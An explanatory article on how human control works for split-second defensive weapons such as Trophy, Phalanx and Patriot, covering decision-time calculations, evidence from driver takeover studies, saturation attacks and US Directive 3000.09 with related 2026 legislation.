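# Human control of defensive weapons that must fire faster than people can react

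## What split-second defences are and how they fire

Split-second defences are weapons that protect a vehicle, ship, base or city by destroying rockets, shells, missiles or drones in the last stretch of their flight. A radar finds the incoming object, a computer works out where it is heading, and a gun or launcher fires at it. In the fastest cases, this happens before the people under attack know they have been shot at. Most split-second defences belong to the wider class of air defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that at least 89 states operate air defence systems.

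Suppose a fighter in a building fires a rocket-propelled grenade at an Israeli Merkava Mk 4 tank. The tank carries Trophy, an active protection system, which is a vehicle-mounted system that detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys or diverts it just before impact. Four radar antennas cover the full circle around the turret, as Lappin explains in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a datasheet from the American supplier Leonardo DRS, describes the steps that follow. The radar detects and classifies the grenade. A computer tracks it, calculates where a countermeasure could meet it, and alerts the crew and the battle management system, the network through which units share information about the enemy. Trophy fires only if the grenade is going to hit the tank. One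 of two rotating launchers then turns and fires a spread of metal slugs, which usually wreck the warhead without setting it off. Trophy also gives the crew the shooter's position.

The system must detect and react to a grenade within milliseconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*, so the alert comes too late for the crew to act on it. The crew exercise control earlier, by switching the system on and, if they choose, marking out safety zones for friendly soldiers on foot near the tank. Leonardo DRS, which has a commercial interest in the system, advertises an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no figure.

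The grenade is a time-critical attack, meaning the defenders must respond within seconds or less. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one. An operator facing thirty slow drones may have plenty of time for the first and none for the last ten. The US Department of Defense used both terms in its 2012 directive, which allowed supervised autonomous weapons to intercept such attacks on crewed platforms and installations.

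### The main families

Active protection systems guard a single vehicle and the people in it. Trophy stops shoulder-fired rockets, anti-tank guided missiles and shaped-charge tank shells. It weighs 820 kg in its version for heavy vehicles and 480 kg in a lighter version. Iron Fist does the same job, and Jacqueline Viteznik groups the two systems in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

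Ships faced this problem earlier. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies began to worry that their defences reacted too slowly. The United States responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that protects a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past its outer defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun first went to sea in 1980, fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes the purpose of such guns as "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

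Phalanx also serves on land as the gun of C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which US forces used to protect bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its rounds self-destruct in the air so that those that miss do not fall on people around the base. The system also sounds an alarm and a voice repeats "incoming", which gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*.

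Longer-range missile defences protect much larger areas. Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, protects an area on land against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Aegis, the radar and weapon-control system of many US warships, can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once, according to an article in War on the Rocks. These systems often give a person more time to react than Trophy does, but the sky they monitor is much more confusing because it also contains airliners and friendly jets.

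Anti-drone defences are a further family, and some of them are older weapons. The current Phalanx can engage drones as well as missiles. In August 2025 a US air defence brigade fired the land version at Fort Bliss, Texas, for the first time in over a decade, and CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025) lists drones among the threats that such gunnery prepares crews to face. Rafael, the Israeli developer of Trophy, has upgraded it against drones and against missiles that dive on a tank from above. Newer defences include purpose-built guns and small interceptor drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Pentagon memo of November 2026 intended to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons. A single drone is usually slow enough for a person to judge, so the number of drones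 in a swarm pushes defenders towards automatic fire more than their speed does.

### The engagement sequence

All of these weapons go through roughly the same six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and assess. Engineers divide the sequence in different ways, and some systems combine two steps. A person can enter the sequence at different points, with very different effects.

In the *detect* step, the radar sweeps its sector and picks out an object that might be a threat. In the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered radar reports by hand before passing them to the fighter squadrons. Software does this in a modern system, and a person influences the detect step mainly in advance, by deciding when the radar is on and which directions it covers.

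*Track.* The computer uses repeated measurements to calculate the object's course and speed, then predicts where it will go and where an interceptor could meet it. No operator could do this arithmetic in time, but an operator can compare the track with information the radar cannot measure, such as a radio call from a pilot or news that friendly aircraft are returning.

The computer classifies the object by its trajectory and speed. According to Bode and Watts, larger systems also check the track against approved engagement zones, which are based on data about civilian and friendly flight paths, and some systems send an identification signal to which friendly aircraft reply. Human knowledge can add most at this step. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls its algorithms "brittle" because they cope badly with unusual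 or ambiguous situations. Operators must then handle those situations, if they have the time and expertise. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more harmless objects can cause confusion. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft, one after electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track.

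Hawley's comparison also matters for the other families, because the need for a person at this step depends on what else is in the air. Hardly anything harmless flies at a tank on the path and at the speed of an anti-tank rocket, so a wrong classification is less likely to kill an innocent person there than in Patriot's airspace, although the slugs can still hit a bystander.

*Decide.* If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them by rules that people programmed beforehand. The system then either recommends a shot and waits for a person to authorise it, or fires unless a person stops it. These two arrangements may lead to the same result in an attack that lasts minutes, but they differ a good deal in one that lasts seconds, because an operator who does nothing prevents the shot under the first and permits it under the second.

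In the firing step, the launcher releases its interceptor or the gun starts shooting. According to a 2007 briefing by Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, the system measures how far its rounds miss and keeps correcting its aim as it fires. An operator can stop the burst but not the rounds that have already left the barrel. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, but Trophy's slugs cover their short distance far too fast for an operator to intervene.

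In the last step, assessment, the system checks whether the target is still coming, then fires again or turns to the next one. Phalanx also does this by itself. The pause after an engagement may be a person's first real chance to check whether the system shot at the right thing, and to change its settings or switch it off if it did not. In a saturation attack there may be no pause, because the last step for one target runs into the first step for another.

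### In, on and off the loop

Writers usually treat the sequence as a loop and describe the human role by the person's position relative to it. A person is *in the loop* if someone must approve each shot. A person is *on the loop* if the machine selects and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it; the US directive now calls such a machine an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A person is *off the loop* if nobody takes part once the machine is on. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, describes off-the-loop systems as ones that can select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input or oversight". The word "contemporaneous" means that this description still allows for everything people did beforehand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives "human out of the loop" and "full autonomy" as other names for this arrangement.

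These terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, as the Phalanx gun shows. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes two primary modes. In manual mode, the system finds the target, identifies it as a threat and shows a "recommend fire" indication, and then the operator, who is in the loop, fires. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, engages it and assesses the result, while the operator is on the loop, with a manual override to break off the engagement. Only orders and habits keep the operator at the control panel. If the operator leaves, the gun's hardware and software go on working exactly as before, but the operator is now off the loop.

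Armed forces differ in how much human approval they require before these weapons fire. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) describes gun crews who wait for a sergeant at a radar monitor to give the word before the land version of Phalanx engages. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British parliament that in UK operations a human must authorise weapons release, even for Phalanx. An Aegis commander can choose among four levels of autonomy and assign different levels to different kinds of threat. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar practice with newer attack drones, some of which could reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but still wait for an operator's consent because the manufacturer and the user have set them up that way.

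An inspector therefore cannot determine the degree of human control from a technical drawing or the name of the operating mode. Bode and Watts set out five levels of control and find that two of them tend to merge in air defence. On paper an operator must approve the target, but when the system runs at machine speed, this approval becomes only a brief chance to object. Trophy is even harder to classify because its crew can switch it off, and so formally supervise it, but are off the loop when it responds to a grenade already in the air.

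Nobody can approve each shot these defences fire, so the usual requirement that a human approve every attack would rule them out. Allowing them means deciding what human control should consist of instead.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and the Israeli rocket defence Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions and not people, and can be overridden by a human. Bode and Watts disagree. They argue that the decisive part of control is what a person can understand, question and stop at the moment of use, and that limits on design and deployment cannot make up for a lack of it. Their evidence comes from 28 air defence systems and several disasters, and it is strong for weapons like Patriot,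 whose operators had a decision to make but too little information. But their catalogue leaves out active protection systems such as Trophy, which defends tanks. The Campaign's third reason does not apply to Trophy, since nobody can override it during the flight of a rocket. People can only control it through engagement limits, meaning the target types, area, directions and period within which they have allowed it to fire on its own. If such limits cannot amount to human control, then a tank crew has no control over Trophy's shots, even when it works as intended.

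## How much time a person has, and how much a person needs

A person can take part in a shot only if the attack leaves enough time. The decision window is the time between the machine's identification of a threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. A short formula gives its length:

decision window = (detection range − minimum interception range) ÷ closing speed − machine time

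The detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the object. The minimum interception range is the shortest distance at which a hit is still useful, since a missile that breaks up just short of a ship showers it with wreckage. Closing speed is how fast the gap shrinks. Machine time is how long the equipment takes to confirm the track, classify the object, turn the launcher and get the interceptor to the meeting point. The formula assumes the attacker flies straight in at a constant speed.

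### A rocket, a missile and a drone

The inputs in these examples are round, illustrative numbers, with figures for real weapons beside them as a check.

Suppose a rocket flies at 300 m/s and a tank's radar first detects it 100 m away. The rocket reaches the tank in a third of a second, which is the most time a person could have to react. If the defence must stop the rocket 10 m from the tank and its computer takes 0.05 s, a quarter of a second remains. Real systems work over similar distances and times. The radar of KAPS, a South Korean active protection system, detects rockets and missiles 100 to 150 m from the tank, and the system destroys them at 10 to 15 m. In tests in February 2012, it did this in 0.2 to 0.3 s. The computer of the Russian system Arena reacts in about 0.05 s.

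An active protection system (APS) has no time to spare for a human reaction. Below the Turret Ring's *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), a survey on a specialist blog, uses the term "minimum defeat distance" for the shortest distance from which an attacker can fire and still leave the system time to respond. Against a projectile travelling at 300 m/s, a system that needs 0.3 s has a minimum defeat distance of 90 m. Adding only 0.2 s for a human reaction would increase it to 150 m, and the system could not respond in time to a shot fired from any closer.

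A longer shot can give the crew time to react. A guided missile flying at 200 m/s takes ten seconds to travel 2 km. Trophy's alert includes the direction of the threat, and its radar calculates the time to impact, according to European Security & Defence (2022). If the radar detects such a missile early, the crew may have several seconds to reverse behind a wall, or even to stop the system from firing.

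The curve of the Earth limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a missile that skims the sea. The distance to the radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can therefore detect a missile at a height of 5 m from about 28 km. Suppose the ship must stop the missile 1 km out and the machine needs 5 s. A person then has 85 s if the missile flies at 300 m/s, a speed typical of missiles just below the speed of sound, like the French Exocet. At 900 m/s, which is typical of supersonic missiles like the Russian-Indian BrahMos, the person has 25 s.

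These windows are upper limits, because waves and coastline can hide a low missile long after it has crossed the horizon. If the ship first detects the missile at 5 km, a person has 8 s with the slower missile. The faster one leaves no time for a person, because it covers the remaining 4 km in 4.4 s and the machine needs 5 s.

A drone that flies at 40 m/s and is first detected at 1 km has 800 m to cover before it reaches a minimum interception range of 200 m. That takes 20 s, of which the machine uses perhaps a second. This speed (144 km/h) is realistic for a fast small attack drone and somewhat below the roughly 180 km/h of the long-range Shahed type. A jet-powered drone at 150 m/s would cover the same distance in about 5 s. The original Arena engaged only objects that flew between 70 and 700 m/s, so it would not have engaged the slower drone.

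### From reacting to understanding

A person's fastest response is one prepared movement to one expected signal, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. This simple reaction takes about 0.2 s in the laboratory, which would use up most of the time available to respond to the rocket. It would also contribute nothing, because a person who presses the button at every alarm does the same thing as the automatic trigger, but more slowly.

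Choosing takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of several lamps lit up. The time they needed grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, a relation now known as Hick's law:

T = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time needed to see the signal and move the hand, and b is the extra time for each added unit of uncertainty. With plausible laboratory values of 0.2 s for a and 0.15 s for b, a choice between two options takes 0.44 s and a choice among seven takes 0.65 s. The number of buttons is therefore a minor problem for a weapon operator. Hick's participants already knew which key belonged to which lamp, but an operator must first work out whether "fire" or "hold" is right.

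Operators need situation awareness to judge whether an object is a threat. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides this awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what it will do next. An air defence operator might perceive a fast track descending towards the base, understand that it is a returning friendly jet with a faulty transponder, and foresee that it will turn onto its landing approach. An operator who reaches only the first level sees a fast, descending, unidentified object and could mistake it for an attack.

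### Drivers who take back control

The largest body of evidence on how much time a person needs comes from studies of automated cars. In these studies, a driver may be reading when the system encounters something it cannot handle and sounds an alarm. Researchers then measure how soon and how well the driver acts.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!”*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator at 120 km/h and gave them a visual task on a screen. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved away to reveal a crash in the lane ahead, and the system signalled them to take over either 5 s or 7 s before impact. Another 17 people drove the same route without automation. With 5 s of warning, drivers began to brake after 2.1 s on average and to steer after 2.3 s. With 7 s, they braked after 3.1 s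 and steered after 3.7 s.

The drivers with less time reacted faster but did worse. They checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and three of them stopped dead or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. Even the 7 s group did worse than the people who had been driving all along. Their acceleration was about three times that of the manual drivers with the same 7 s, and about twice that of the manual drivers with only 5 s. Only 28 automated and 13 manual drivers were left in the analysis. The difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant, but the difference between automated and manual driving was.

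Acting and understanding take different amounts of time. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested people's understanding of traffic without having them drive. They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting between 1 and 20 s, with four or six other cars, and then asked them to reconstruct the final moment as seen from above. As the scenes got longer, errors in the number and position of the cars stopped falling somewhere between 7 and 12 s, but errors in their relative speeds were still falling at 20 s. An air defence operator needs to know an aircraft's position and also its relative speed, which helps to predict where it will be.

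Hidden hazards also take time to spot. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 s before a possible hazard appeared. The drivers needed at least 8 s to spot a concealed pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving manually. In a Dutch simulator, drivers who had been playing a tablet game looked at 29% of such hazards after a 4 s warning and 47% after 6 s.

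There is evidence that a person may not need the whole picture to make the right choice. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), 32 people watched driving clips, some of which ended just short of a stationary car, and chose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. They chose poorly after 1 s of viewing. After 3 to 9 s they were right in 75 to 80% of the dangerous scenes and about 95% of the harmless ones, and watching for longer than 3 s hardly helped. Of those who correctly swerved right, 31% did not afterwards report the car that had blocked the left lane. Either they had taken the car into account and then forgotten it, or they had guessed correctly.

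In the same experiment, people took about 2 s on average to choose after the clip had ended, so a choice based on a 3 s clip took about 5 s in total. By the end of the 1 s clips, only 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror when there was danger ahead, compared with 48% when there was no danger. An operator who stares at the most threatening track could similarly miss the friendly aircraft beside it.

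Reviews that pool the experiments give an average time for the first response, but results vary widely around it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. The average was 2.72 s, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. In conditions with a slow mean, times also varied widely. Drivers with no reason to hurry can take even longer. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over during ordinary simulated motorway driving at 70 mph, in an experiment described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

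Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to estimate how much warning drivers need before taking control. They subtracted drivers' takeover times, which averaged 2.65 s, from the warning times recommended in ten experiments. This left a buffer of 6 s for carrying out the manoeuvre well. The total of 8 to 9 s is less exact than it looks, because eight of the ten experiments recommended at least the longest warning they had tested, so the buffer partly reflects which warning times the researchers chose. The review also found that very long warnings can be counterproductive, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

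### From the motorway to the radar screen

ARI applies these times from driving studies fairly directly to people at weapon consoles, because research on weapon operators is limited. It argues for a minimum of five seconds before lethal decisions that are not time-critical. It treats three seconds as the least time needed for even minimal awareness, and seven as the point after which more time brings diminishing returns. The seven-second figure fits the driving results for the positions of other cars, but not for their speeds.

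A weapon operator has several advantages over a driver. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them by 1.3 s. A trained crew on alert has practised many times, expects an attack and has nothing else in its hands. Simulators may also exaggerate the delay. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 1.14 s across 1,143 takeovers in real automated cars from four manufacturers. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from driving on a real road and how much from the kind of driver, since people testing a car watch it closely.

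The operator's task is also harder than the driver's in other ways, which have more to do with judgement than speed. A driver looks through a windscreen at a familiar kind of scene and has to avoid an obstacle regardless of who owns it. An operator looks at symbols and must work out identity and intent, which the screen may not show. A driver who is unsure can brake, which usually reduces the harm, but an operator has no such default, because holding fire may lose the ship and firing may kill a friendly crew. The driving experiments mostly tested whether people knew where the cars were and how fast they were moving, so they provide little evidence about how long it takes to interpret an ambiguous track.

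The driving figures therefore seem a reasonable lower limit for the time a person needs to judge an unfamiliar or ambiguous object, but they probably overstate the time needed for a simple, well-rehearsed response. Patriot's record is consistent with this. One of the two friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado jet, and according to ARI, the trained operator at the console had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. One accident cannot show that more time would have saved the crew, particularly as the system had presented the jet as a threat.

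The operator's knowledge before the alarm may matter more than any of these differences. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, people who had been driving by hand responded to the crash in about half the time. Those in the 5 s group averaged 1.2 s, though there were only four of them. An operator who has followed the air picture for an hour already understands much of the situation when a threat appears, while one who turns to the screen when the alarm sounds has to work it all out within the decision window.

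### When there are more targets than decisions

So far each attack has had one target. In a saturation attack, the targets also have to share the operator's time.

Suppose ten drones like the one above appear together at 1 km, leaving the operator 20 s before they reach the 200 m line. Suppose also that a considered decision takes 4 s. That is optimistic given the roughly 5 s in the video experiment, but it fits an operator who already knows the surroundings and only has to examine the new track. Ten decisions take 40 s, so the operator finishes the fifth just as the drones reach the line, and the other five get no decision. If the machine needs even one second of the 20 s, the fifth drone also gets through before the operator has decided.

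In general, when N targets arrive together, one operator can consider all of them only if N × s is no greater than W, where s is the time per decision and W is the decision window. For a continuing stream, what matters is the arrival rate λ, the number of new targets per second. The queue outgrows the operator whenever

λ × s > 1

that is, whenever new targets arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. With c operators who share the work perfectly, the limit rises from 1 to c. If a drone arrives every 3 s and each decision takes 4 s, one operator can judge at most three in four, however long the shift and however good the display.

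An operator starts missing deadlines before reaching that limit, because attacks do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose drones arrive at random, one every 4.4 s on average. The operator is busy 90% of the time and can in principle keep up. But random arrivals bunch together, and the standard queueing formula for a fixed decision time gives an average wait of 18 s before the operator starts on a new drone. The 4 s decision brings the total to 22 s, which is 2 s more than the time available. An operator who is fast enough on average would therefore still miss many deadlines.

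Adding operators helps if they can divide the sky so that no two work on the same track. Judging a group at once also helps. If ten drones approach from the same direction at the same speed, an operator might spend 4 s approving fire against all of them. This saves time because the operator doesn't examine each object, but it also means the approval would cover a friendly drone flying home among the ten.

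With automatic fire, targets no longer wait for a person's approval, but the machine still has its own limits. 24 Канал's *Російський танк навчили відбивати FPV* (2026) reports that a Russian tank with Arena-M, the current version of Arena, intercepted Ukrainian attack drones during an assault, and that the Ukrainians had to send several to exhaust its charges. A military that gives up individual approval to survive saturation attacks may therefore still be overwhelmed by a large enough one.

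### Three classes of attack

The time available and the time a person needs together suggest three classes. The boundaries are approximate because they rest mainly on data from drivers who were unprepared for the situation.

A person cannot make a decision when the window is shorter than about 3 s. An operator may manage to press a button in that time, but only as a reflex. In one simulator experiment, few drivers with 2 s of warning got safely through a hazard, while those with 5 s did considerably better. People can therefore control the response to an attack this fast only through decisions they make before it begins.

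A veto is possible when an operator on the loop has roughly 3 to 10 s, because they need only recognise a reason to stop the machine. This is realistic if they already know the reason, for example that a friendly helicopter is due from the north, but much less realistic if they have to discover it from the screen.

*Considered approval is possible* with more than about 10 s for an operator who starts unprepared, and perhaps with 4 or 5 s for one who has been following the situation. An ambiguous track may require 20 s or more. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) recommend that operators actively consent to the machine's actions, except when the available time is close to zero. They argue that giving consent keeps people engaged and so counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.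 Their essay proposes experiments but does not report any, though its exception is consistent with these time estimates.

A single weapon can face all of these classes of attack in one afternoon. The following table covers one anti-drone gun. It assumes a drone speed of 40 m/s and a minimum interception range of 200 m, and it leaves out machine time.

| Situation | Time available | What a person can do |
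|---|---|---|
| One drone, detected at 1 km | 20 s | Considered approval |
| One drone, detected at 400 m as it comes round a building | 5 s | Veto, or approval by an operator who has kept up with the picture |
| One drone, detected at 250 m | 1.25 s | Nothing |
| Ten drones, detected together at 1 km | 20 s for all ten | Considered approval of five at most |

The gun and its software are the same in every row of the table. Moving the gun from an open field to a street is enough to take it from the first row to the third, and the operator cannot change the firing mode in the 1.25 s after a drone appears. Whoever places the gun in the street has to decide beforehand whether it may fire on its own there, or accept that some drones will get through.

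## Which defences qualify for separate rules

A rule that lets defensive weapons fire on their own must define which weapons it covers. If the definition is too narrow, a ship's crew must approve shots they have no time to consider. If it is too wide, an armed force can avoid the stricter rules for weapons that search for people by calling almost any automatic weapon a defence.

### The argument and where it is weak

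The case for separate rules has four premises. The attack leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. The target is a munition or a machine, not a person. The defence fires only near what it protects and within limits that people have set. People will die if it doesn't fire. If all this is true, requiring a person to approve each shot would get people killed without protecting anyone, and human control has to take another form.

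The conditions depend on one another, so a defence that meets only three of the four may have no case for separate rules. Soldiers who walk into an ambush have no time to react, but few people would conclude that a machine should be allowed to pick out the ambushers and shoot them. A weapon that attacked only unstaffed radar stations would spare people, but its users could nearly always wait for a human decision.

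Whether people have time to react depends on the engagement, but a legal category usually covers a weapon. The operator of an anti-drone gun may have ample time in an open field and almost none in a street. If the gun qualifies for separate rules because of the street, it may also fire automatically in the field, where the operator could have judged the target. An army can also shorten its own time to decide by buying a short-range radar or putting the gun behind a row of houses, and then it needs the automatic mode. Commanders will object, fairly, that they seldom choose where the enemy attacks. That supports permitting automatic fire according to the time available at each site, but not a permanent licence for the gun.

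Designers intend these weapons to target munitions, but the weapons act on radar tracks that resemble munitions. In 2003, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing its crew. A separate rule for weapons that target munitions would in practice cover weapons that target whatever they classify as munitions. This objection is serious for Patriot, which operates in crowded airspace, and much weaker for Trophy.

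The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, offers a better version of the premise. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, from objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A machine that has learned to attack the bus may strike it after it returns to civilian use, whereas a missile in flight never becomes a civilian object. This version of the premise is about how stable the target's status is, which a designer can assess in advance.

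The premise is strong for shells, rockets and missiles but weak for small drones, which now drive much of the demand for automatic defence. A shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is a military objective because of its use, but civilians use the same model to film weddings. A radar that measures size, speed and course may not be able to tell the armed drone from the civilian one.

A critic of the third premise can object that a small area may still be full of people. In a city with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, nearly 8,000 people live within 500 m of a defended building. The system may also extend well beyond the defended area. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another part of the network confirms it and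 a weapon elsewhere fires. These roles can change with the circumstances. A base whose gun fires on data from a radar 50 km away is still defending only itself, but the officer who set the gun's limits may know nothing about that radar's faults.

The premise that failing to fire costs lives holds up if it is limited to cases where a particular object will probably kill people unless someone stops it now, and where shooting it probably won't kill anyone. Without those limits, the premise leaves out the lives that firing can cost and is wrong about attacks that would kill nobody, such as a rocket heading for an empty field. It would also justify destroying an enemy battery before it opens fire, since that saves lives too, and an army can describe nearly any attack as the prevention of a later one. Interception differs because the weapon is already on its way and the defender only stops it.

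With these changes, the argument is sound for the core cases, where a weapon automatically intercepts munitions in flight, within seconds and close to the people it protects. Even then, it excuses people only from approving each shot. They are still responsible for setting limits beforehand, monitoring the weapon where possible and answering for mistakes.

### What the US directive exempts

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, lets human-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. This permission covers only "local defense", which means static defence of a manned installation or onboard defence of a manned platform, such as a ship or a tank.

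This wording follows the four premises. "Time-critical or saturation" covers the lack of time, and the exclusion of human targets covers the nature of the target. "Local", "static" and "onboard" set the bounds, and "manned" ensures that lives are at stake. The clause also requires supervision, a fifth condition that the argument does not strictly need and that a system as fast as Trophy can meet only in a limited sense.

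The 2023 revision of the directive extended the separate rules to networked defence, in which the weapon need not be at the place it protects, and to the defence of unmanned vehicles. Networked defence stretches the idea of a local defence, but the people in the defended place are still in danger. Protecting unmanned vehicles is harder to justify on the original argument, because an attack on one directly threatens only a machine. Lives may depend on the vehicle indirectly, for instance if it is carrying ammunition to soldiers under fire, but the revised rules do not require such a link.

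A weapon covered by the clause goes through the ordinary approval process for new equipment, without senior review. An autonomous weapon outside it, and outside two similar clauses for semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones, needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2012 version, these are two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

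The exemption removes two rounds of review by senior officials but no other important requirement. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements and undergo a legal review. Its design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how it uses force. The senior officials would have checked mostly the same things, so how much the exemption matters depends on whether the ordinary process catches the problems those three officials would have caught.

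The exemption also depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so a gun that is exempt on a ship's deck might not be exempt in another role. Commanders must get the senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the clause.

The US directive does not require a human in the loop, although it is widely believed to. Just Security points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean constant control by an operator, and that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

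The directive also allows autonomous weapons that fall outside the exemption if the three officials approve them. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review's requirements, except the legal check. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this. The Pentagon has permitted the kind of automatic fire Phalanx uses in a public document since 2012, so such fire does not breach American policy.

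### Washington in 2026

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 boundary presumably still stands. In late July, while the update was still pending, Just Security recommended clearer definitions over a wholesale rewrite. It also warned that rules about a single "weapon system" will fit badly once weapons become parts of a larger network, which is already a difficulty for networked defence.

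Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. On 4 June Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Under section 9, nothing in the bill would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats", provided that human supervision "remains part of the operational design".

Section 9 sets a much wider boundary than the directive does. It does not require the defence to be local, the attack to be too fast or too large for people to handle, or anyone to be inside the defended place. It also does not exclude human targets, and a crewed bomber is an incoming threat. Its effect is more modest, however, because it protects interceptors only from prohibition. They would apparently still have to meet the bill's other requirements, such as keeping records of how a weapon selected its targets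 and what its operators did.

Section 4 makes the position less clear. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to certify any autonomous weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before it enters service. Phalanx is capable of that, because the gun works the same way when its operator walks away. On a strict reading it would therefore need certification, though a lenient reader could argue that supervision is part of its operational design and that section 9 protects it. Even the lenient reading is uncertain for Trophy, because counting its on-off switch as supervision would mean that almost every weapon is supervised.

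The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the sections on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons but also include substantial portions of Kelly's. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. It is unclear whether the draft includes Kelly's section 9. Without that section, a legal duty to provide a means of intervention would be hard to reconcile with a system that finishes its work in a fraction of a second. Kelly's own text softens that duty with the words "when appropriate given system design". The June text is a committee draft and has no legal force unless both chambers pass a final version and it becomes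 law.

The Arms Control Association also reports that the draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds. If the office cannot check properly, a boundary that depends on its certification will be unreliable. Section 111 of H.R. 8800, a House bill, uses the phrase "minimal operator intervention", which could describe an operator who watches closely and rarely acts, or one who has almost nothing to do with the weapon.

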